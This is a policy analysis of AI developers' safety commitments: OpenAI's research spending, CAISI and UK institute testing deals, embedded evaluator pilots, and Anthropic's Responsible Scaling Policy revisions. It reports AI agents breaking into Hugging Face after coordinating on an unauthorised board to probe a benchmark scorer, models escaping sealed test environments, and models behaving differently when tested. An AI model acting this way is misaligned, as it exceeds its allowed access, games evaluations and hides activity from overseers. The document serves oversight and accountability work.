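Monitoring is mainly a safeguard, and it would count towards the old pledge only under Kwon's broad reading, though it may do more for safety this year than a long research project. The company also said it was "investing significantly more" to intervene faster when models misbehave, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Like the Seoul pledge's promise to invest, this commitment includes no figure.

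OpenAI's grants to outsiders have clearer amounts. In November 2026 the company committed $2 million to a network of researchers who study AI and children (*Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*). The money supports tools for measuring AI's risks and benefits for young people. OpenAI has also contributed to the UK's Alignment Project, which is much closer in subject to Superalignment.

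### Papers, people, money and chips

The paper count in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* stops at March 2025, and OpenAI has released several generations of models since then. The yes-or-no scores by Wang and colleagues stop at the end of 2024. The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 is more current, but its grades don't show whether a company's published research rose or fell.

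Probably none of these methods would have detected the end of Superalignment. Papers take months to write, so those the team had begun could still appear after it closed and add to OpenAI's total. Researchers whom OpenAI reassigned could also publish from their new teams. OpenAI's pass in the yes-or-no scoring was based on its Preparedness Framework and didn't depend on alignment papers.

A more useful count would cover the papers OpenAI publishes each year on each subject it listed in 2023, such as AI systems that help evaluate other AI systems, automated interpretability, and tests on deliberately misaligned models. Whoever does the count could publish the list of papers so that others could dispute what belongs on it.

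OpenAI's own labels are not a reliable guide to how much safety research it publishes. In mid-November 2026, the nine latest posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page included the launch of a cybersecurity model, an addendum to a safety report and an account of how OpenAI had disrupted deceptive operations. Judging by the titles, the post closest to alignment research was "How we detect frontier model misalignment", which OpenAI had labelled "Security". Counting only the posts labelled "Safety" would miss it, while counting every post on the page would overstate the amount of research.

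Staff numbers show a decline in research sooner than papers do, because the drop in papers comes only after people have left. The Superalignment team's 25 members were a usable baseline until OpenAI spread them across the company. Since then outsiders have mostly had lists of departures, which make any company look as if it is shrinking because reporters seldom write about replacements. The Next Web, citing Axios, reports another run of departures in 2026, including OpenAI's head of ethics and several senior alignment staff. Without hiring figures, these departures are evidence of turnover and perhaps of discontent, but not of a smaller research effort.

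Spending combines salaries, grants and chips in one figure, which makes it convenient for comparing companies. But it is a poor guide to change over time, because the price of computing falls and AI researchers' pay can rise quickly. A company could spend twice as much on the same number of people and run no more experiments.

Compute is the right measure for research that depends on large experiments, as the Superalignment team's more ambitious ideas did. It is a poor measure of the work of a theorist who needs only a few chips, and counting chip-hours can mislead because newer chips do more computation per hour. Yet OpenAI could report compute without a new accounting system, since it was already dividing compute among its teams every quarter in 2023. It would need to decide which projects count as alignment research, keep to that definition, and let an outsider check a sample of the projects.

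Four outside firms may soon be able to check whether OpenAI's researchers have enough computing power. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire deep access to its internal systems. Depending on what each assessment needs, the firms may see unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI's description of the access does not mention compute budgets, but it does include discussions with the company's researchers, who would know whether they were still short of chips.

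## Joint research with government institutes and outside evaluators

OpenAI's agreement with the four firms is one of several arrangements under which AI companies let outsiders study the risks of their unreleased models. Government institutes were early partners, and non-profit evaluators have since gained much deeper access. But the companies still have a large say in what outside partners may see and publish.

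### The American agreements

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also study how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

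Testing before release gives a company time to fix what the testers find, while testing afterwards shows how well the safeguards hold once the public has had a chance to attack them. Joint research is a separate task, because an institute that only runs existing tests won't learn whether those tests are any good.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. NIST's announcement includes no terms on confidentiality or withdrawal, but a company that has made no binding promise can presumably stop sending models at any time.

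In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The article adds that CAISI's core work of testing models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry stayed largely the same.

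Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI on 5 May 2026, and CAISI renegotiated the two earlier agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. Meta and Amazon were not among the five companies with agreements. The table compares the 2024 announcement with NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
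| Companies | Anthropic, OpenAI | The same two, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Access | Major new models, before and after release | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Research | How to evaluate capabilities and safety risks, and how to reduce the risks | "Targeted research" on capabilities and AI security |
| Government participants | The institute, with its British partner | CAISI and experts from other agencies, with classified testing possible |
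| Aims | Safe innovation and the science of AI safety | Security, voluntary product improvements and knowledge of international AI competition |

The word "safety" does not appear in the 2026 announcement. The research also looks narrower, since the 2024 version explicitly included methods of reducing risks. CAISI may still do such work as security research, but the new wording gives it less reason to study harms unrelated to national security, such as discrimination.

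The access, on the other hand, may have become more useful. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus may still be able to do so. With the refusals switched off, evaluators can measure what an attacker would get from the model after defeating its safeguards. Few companies would give such a version to someone they didn't trust to keep it secure.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Much less of this work is public. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities that CAISI carried out with the UK AI Security Institute. All three models come from Chinese developers, which have no such agreement with CAISI. The Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use the findings when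 they buy AI or protect infrastructure.

CAISI's institutional position is not very secure. Its director, Chris Fall, took over after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job within four days. Tom's Hardware, citing the Washington Post, attributes Burns's removal to White House concern about his ties to Anthropic. Burns had given up his Anthropic equity to take the post. CAISI also had no permanent legal standing in May 2026, so a later administration could close it much more easily than an agency created by Congress.

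The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which four senators from both parties introduced in February, would establish CAISI in law and so protect it from closure. Under the bill, CAISI would assess AI systems using "publicly available or voluntarily provided information", so companies would still decide whether to give it their unreleased models.

A government that tests a company's models may also be in a dispute with that company. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to lower its safeguards on autonomous weapons, and the two sides were still in court in May. Anthropic still renegotiated its testing agreement. This suggests that technical cooperation can continue during a serious political dispute, though a company might reasonably hesitate to give a model without safeguards to a government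 it is suing.

CAISI is also looking for ways to reduce how much companies must rely on trust. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in March it began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on methods for evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential. If the methods work, companies could have fewer grounds for refusing a test.

### The unpublished review framework

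On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created another route for voluntary testing. The order, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up two things:

- a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency designates a model a "covered frontier model";
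- a voluntary framework through which developers can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive it early.

Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to those partners, who may receive it before the public does. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could comply by offering a single day. The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model with alarming biological capabilities but modest hacking ability would not be covered. The order also bars using this section to create a mandatory licence for new models.

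Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes the order as the first of the administration's AI orders to give the federal government a role in proactively assessing the security capabilities of advanced AI. The earlier orders mostly dealt with deregulation and state laws.

Officials finished the framework on time but did not publish it. A White House official confirmed its completion on 3 August without describing the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August, and that companies without an invitation would find it hard to decide whether to take part. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models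 remains hidden* found the text still unpublished on 10 September.

The day before, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations sent Trump a letter asking him to release the framework. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right, and Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts, but wanted the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operation made public. They also argued that Congress needed to see the framework while working on AI legislation, and that sharing it only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. Stan (2026) likewise reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

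The letter's case for publishing the rules is strong because publishing them doesn't require publishing any test. An attacker might learn something from the classified cyber tests, but would gain little from knowing how long a review lasts or what a company promises when it joins. The rules would also show whether the framework includes joint research. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it doesn't require anyone to use the access to develop better tests.

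### The British institute and its grants

The UK AI Security Institute also depends on companies for early access, and it received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public did. When a company cooperates, the institute can run the same test on successive versions of a model. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the institute's 32-step simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May a newer version completed it in 6 of 10.

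The rise is suggestive but not conclusive. If both versions were equally capable and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, the newer version would have at least six of those successes about 18 percent of the time by chance alone. A simulated network may also be easier to attack than a real one with people defending it. Even so, this is better evidence than a developer's own description of its progress, because an outside body set the task and both versions attempted it.

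The institute also funds other people's research through the Alignment Project, to which OpenAI has contributed. The scheme has £27 million and has announced 60 projects, so their average grant can't be more than £450,000. A government institute runs it, whereas the developers' own association now manages the industry's grant fund. A company can't easily block this research by withholding an unreleased model, since some alignment research, such as mathematical work, doesn't need one.

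### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, METR examined the incident. It worked with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

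Nobody could have counted those messages by testing the finished model from outside. METR also thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers, while Tom's Guide describes them as trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. The distinction affects the remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully would not by itself make the agents less likely to investigate the scorer.

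METR was also investigating incidents at Anthropic, whose models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and entered the systems of outside organisations. METR proposes investigating such cases by reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour, all of which depend on the company's cooperation.

An investigation of this kind begins after the damage is done. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual test before release would not have caught the Hugging Face problem either. The problem arose much earlier in development, and until recently outsiders often received only the final version of a model, shortly before the public did.

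Apollo gives three reasons why late tests miss important risks. A model may cause serious harm while the company is still using it internally. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Finally, models can sometimes recognise a test, and Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI suggests that they may then behave differently. Apollo was already preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the argument about timing holds whoever does the testing.

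### The pledges to embed evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. An embedded evaluator would have access comparable to an employee's and could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Both companies later signed the White House accord, in which they promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord is less specific about access.

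By mid-November the two companies had announced the following arrangements:

| Company | Evaluator | Work | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments | Employee-like access for a team of six; METR publishes the results |
| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Embedded evaluation | Anthropic pays Accenture directly |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
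| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two assessments |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started to receive its access. METR had reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the previous year. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which built the virology test, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

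Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* gives the figure of six people at Anthropic and collects reactions from security companies. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs thought the access was a real step but argued that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He said they would have to read as many documents as an employee while designing their own tests, so some things would go unreviewed. He wanted the team to grow as the models became more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic and hoped other developers would follow.

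OpenAI announced its four partners on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed research plan. The team will investigate whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them, or to do the same for the models that succeed them. The plan has four questions:

1. Does training give models an incentive to do this?
2. Can tests bring the behaviour out?
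3. Does it happen when OpenAI uses the models internally?
4. Could anyone detect the reasoning behind it?

To answer these questions, Apollo will get relevant code and data, including results from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can compare the rewards with the model's available reasoning. It can also put questions to versions of the model from different points in training to find out when a bad tendency appeared, which a test of the final version alone could not show.

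In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its staff will judge how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. The Seoul signatories promised to invest in this type of research, and the pilot lets an outsider say whether the tests are improving.

### How close is this to an employee's access?

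OpenAI's pilot falls well short of the ordinary meaning of Altman's words. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Apollo may examine only agreed claims about specific models over specific periods. OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility, though it agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. It also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names.

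Under these terms, if an employee outside the approved group approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all. None of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx considered this a serious gap because employees can point out problems that outsiders would not think to look for.

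OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It added that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. These answers make the pilot look more reasonable as a first attempt, but the assessors still don't have employee-like access.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners and deserved some credit for acting voluntarily. He thought the pilot plausibly met the company's obligations under the White House accord, but not Altman's pledge of 12 September. OpenAI linked the programme to the accord and did not mention the earlier pledge, which he took as a sign that the company might be retreating to the weaker promise. He hoped the pilot would instead lead to the stronger one.

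The current work is also short. Six people working for four months provide two person-years of labour, and Transluce's visit will be over in six weeks. A company that keeps training new models needs this research to continue. ITPro reports that OpenAI calls this a first phase and expects further embedded engagements in the longer term, so the better test of its pledge will be whether new assessments begin when these end.

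### Can research that depends on goodwill be independent?

In all these arrangements, the company can refuse to take part or to renew its participation without anyone's permission. This gives evaluators a reason to be discreet and lets the company influence which questions they ask. Even an excellent assessment of deceptive models gives the public no information about a risk that the contract does not cover.

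Funding is another problem. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would pay the evaluators and how they could support themselves, in a CNBC report reproduced in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Anthropic was discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. That arrangement protects the non-profits from one form of pressure but limits the work to what donors will pay for.

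The choice of Accenture shows how hard independence is to define. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding equity in the company or depending on it. Accenture is too large to depend on one client, but the two companies have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. That rule would exclude Accenture, and it is safer than Anthropic's because a firm can have a strong commercial reason to please a client even if it doesn't depend on that client.

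Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it remained committed to embedding assessors. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, but it could discourage staff from volunteering information even if OpenAI is right.

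The companies' best reply is that nobody could do this research if everything had to be public. Anthropic argues that some of the information could help malicious actors and that other details, such as how much compute it uses, are commercially sensitive. Evaluators can study this material in private and publish their evidence and conclusions. CAISI's work with models that have no safeguards supports the argument, since releasing those models would create the danger CAISI wants to measure. Trust also makes a company more willing to reveal an embarrassing problem early, when it is easier to fix.

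This reply justifies keeping some evidence secret, but not the limits of the access. Apollo negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work, so it can tell readers that restrictions exist even though OpenAI can restrict the evidence it publishes to support its conclusions. The White House could provide similar information about its review framework without revealing any test questions.

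Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators focus on verifying or refuting specific safety claims by developers, and publish the results. The method could also help check promises to do research. For example, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its compute to safety research. An embedded evaluator could inspect the accounts and publish only whether the company is keeping that pledge, on a stated definition of safety research. OpenAI would not have to reveal its total computing power.

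## How Anthropic and other developers rewrite their own policies

A company that publishes its own safety framework can rewrite it, and outside evaluators can only hold the company to the version in force. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, is an unusually well-documented example. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some revisions made the policy stricter, but the biggest one removed its central promise to stop building more powerful models if the safeguards weren't ready.

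### From the first version to 2.2

The first version of Anthropic's policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original rule that Anthropic must "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its scaling outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures.

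The early policy also called for 1 percent of compute to go to elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do in a test, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort a likely attacker would make. This might require more or less than 1 percent, and outsiders no longer have a number to check.

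With version 2.0, Anthropic also published a list of its own lapses, which few companies do. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Tests in one subject were not designed to establish the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic had also changed its tests of autonomy without first changing the policy, which could be read as requiring that order. Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the testing interval to six months, arguing that three months had forced its teams to run tests when they should have been improving them. That is plausible, but doubling the interval after missing a deadline invites suspicion.

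| Version | Effective date | Added or reworded | Loosened or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Safety levels and the rule on pausing | |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | The 1 percent figure; the three-month test interval; automatic safeguards for models that can replicate on their own |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | A threshold for help to state weapons programmes; two thresholds for AI research instead of one | The promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
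| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | | Protection of models against sophisticated insiders at the third safety level |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Roadmaps, Risk Reports and plans for outside review | The promise to pause if safeguards weren't ready |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | A clearer threshold for AI research; a statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause | |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | More power for Anthropic's trustees over outside reviews | |
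| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | A new definition of the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | A duty to disclose redactions | A narrower threshold for AI research; fewer employees see the full Risk Reports |

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy changed little more than a footnote. The security standard for ASL-3, the third safety level, already did not require protection against insiders working for a highly sophisticated state, and the new text extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main biological danger at this level came from large numbers of users bypassing a model's safeguards, not from the few employees who might be able to steal the model. This reasoning may well be right, but Anthropic relaxed the standard eight days before it first had to meet it, when it activated ASL-3 with the release of Claude Opus 4.

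### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy still described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't keep to similar ones. Version 3.0 instead lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors separately from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone.

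*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gives examples from the first list. Anthropic will keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that cross its chemical and biological thresholds. For models that might carry out serious sabotage, it will describe their capabilities and how it monitors them. Once AI can automate research, it will pursue the relevant safety goals in its new public Frontier Safety Roadmap. The second list is much more demanding. For example, it recommends that a developer whose models automate research should be able to show that even its own chief executive couldn't easily misuse them.

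Some promises to delay remain in an appendix, but they depend on what competitors do. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
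- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but may not delay.

Anthropic makes no promise in the appendix about a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That is probably the most likely situation, and it is where the old promise would have mattered most. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

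Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

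### Risk Reports

The new policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the models Anthropic has released and the riskiest ones it uses internally. For each type of catastrophe, Anthropic describes its evidence, its safeguards and the risk that remains, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. It must also report where its practice departed from the previous report and which Roadmap goals it failed to meet.

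This is a better research record than most pledges require, because the reports come out on a schedule. A company that publishes only when it releases a model can avoid reporting on a dangerous system that it keeps for its own use. A single report can also be extensive. According to its contents page, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, sets out eight claims in the section on misaligned models alone. That section also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the assessment.

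If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to keep it to its public-benefit mission. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide and then tell the board and the trust.

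Anthropic must arrange an outside review of a report if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusion for themselves. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete copy of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

### The Roadmap and its dates

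Anthropic publishes its Roadmap with redactions and keeps a log of changes. The table combines the goals in force on 19 October 2026 with those in *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of goals it has finished, changed or dropped.

| Goal | Target date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Completed on 29 March; no new goal followed |
| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Completed by 2 April |
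| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Fulfilled, according to an update of 8 July |
| First phase of a research environment under extreme security | 15 May, then 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved", without matching work on physical security |
| Prototype that verifies which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Completed |
| Checks that Claude's training and behaviour follow its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
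| Internal red-teaming that matches or beats outside volunteers | 1 January 2027 | Completed on 6 October 2026 |
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Current |
| Automated investigation of attacks that misuse Claude | 1 January 2027 | Current |
| Central records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for threats | 1 January 2027 | Current |
| Policy proposal on the pace of AI development, or an explanation of why there is none | 15 January 2027 | Current |
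| Broad improvements in security | 1 July 2027 | Current; Anthropic added two areas in October |

Anthropic must maintain a Roadmap and report on it, but the goals in it are "not hard commitments". Anthropic says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it can't reach it. It can still drop a goal without breaking the policy, but doing so would leave a record, which most research promises don't ensure.

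The postponed security project is a good example of a defensible change, because even readers who disagree with it can see what Anthropic gave up and why. Ten days before the deadline, Anthropic moved the first phase back by four and a half months. It said it wanted the staff for basic security work, which it expected to reduce risk more, and that early discussions had made it doubt whether isolated networks would be practical within a year or two.

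The retired goal is harder to judge. Anthropic had promised to review a sample of its training data for conflicts with Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants the model to behave. It had also promised to test its alignment methods thoroughly on models that it had deliberately made misaligned. It did review a sample, but sensibly stopped doing so routinely because the review found nothing that existing checks had missed. Anthropic also admits that it tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. It retired the whole goal 18 days after the target date. "Partly missed" would have been a fairer label for the second half, but the archive doesn't mark any goal as missed.

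Since then the Roadmap has had no dated goal for alignment, one of the four areas it is supposed to cover. Anthropic says it is reconsidering which goals would help. Meanwhile, when it deploys a model trained on a new version of its constitution, it promises to update the public version to match within 90 days, but this doesn't commit it to doing research.

### An automated system against human volunteers

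The completed red-teaming goal had the clearest test of success. Anthropic pays outside volunteers who find jailbreaks in its classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. In February 2026 it set out to build an internal method at least as good as all those volunteers combined. It was only moderately confident of succeeding because this was "a research problem".

Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with bounties it had run between April and September. The test paired eight questions about biological weapons with three generations of classifier, for 24 combinations. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and tied it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

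If the result holds up, Anthropic can check a new classifier almost as soon as it has built one. But Anthropic designed the test, ran it and judged the outcome, and by 19 October it had not published the detailed account it promised. The original goal also covered chemical weapons, but the reported comparison did not. The eight questions may also suit an automated system better than the next problem will. An outside group could settle much of this by repeating the comparison on questions that Anthropic hasn't seen.

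### Who approves a change and who hears about a breach

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and log the differences, but it doesn't have to give advance notice. It announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect.

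Anthropic's version log is informative about small revisions. It links to marked-up copies showing the changes in versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.4, but has none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be almost unreadable, but the entry for 3.0 doesn't list the differences either and only refers readers to a separate post. Zhu found that developers' own accounts miss many material changes, which is a reason to want a full list, especially when the changes are large.

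Anthropic's descriptions of version 3.1 also differ slightly. On the web page, the company calls the updates minor and says neither significantly changes the substance. In the changelog, it says much the same but acknowledges "some substantive changes" to the threshold for AI research.

Anthropic employees can report possible breaches anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who doesn't report to that officer. Complaints about the officer must go to at least one board member. Anthropic must investigate promptly, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter. It may not use non-disparagement clauses to discourage staff from raising safety concerns. In March 2026 it published an update that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

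About once a year, Anthropic must also hire an outside party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not assess whether Anthropic's decisions were good. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a serious safety risk, it must tell the board and "may" also tell the public.

### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy when it was close to the policy's threshold for automating AI research. On 10 February 2026, it wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the promise to pause.

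Versions 3.1 and 3.4 then changed the definition. A company crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress. The second test requires two years of progress in one. Suppose a normal year triples both compute and the efficiency of algorithms, multiplying "effective" compute by 9. At double the rate, a single year would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. Doubling the research team's productivity would not be enough, because doubling effort doesn't necessarily double progress.

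Under version 3.4, the threshold is crossed only if the overall pace of research rises. It would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research enormously but other factors slowed it just as much. Anthropic argues that the trend might then continue without accelerating, and that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. This reason is coherent, but the change narrowed the test one week before 15 July, the date the August Risk Report used for its assessment.

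METR reviewed that part of the report with access to a private version. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a best estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That range extends well below a doubling, so the figures alone can't show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought it looked as if Anthropic had.

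Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to verify. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that publishing what drives the acceleration would help other developers go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stood in relation to its policy.

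On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but the difference affects Anthropic's obligations. The compulsory outside review applies to reports on a "highly capable" model, and a company that expects its next model to meet the threshold can argue that it doesn't yet have such a model.

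Anthropic had thought automated research plausible "as soon as early 2027" and expected to finish most of its Roadmap goals by then. But when it declared the threshold met, the central records of its AI development were not due for another seven weeks, and it had just retired the alignment goal. The policy still includes systematic alignment assessments among Anthropic's plans for this threshold. However, according to a footnote, the table of plans only summarises commitments made elsewhere, so it is unclear how binding this one is now that the matching Roadmap goal has gone.

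### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

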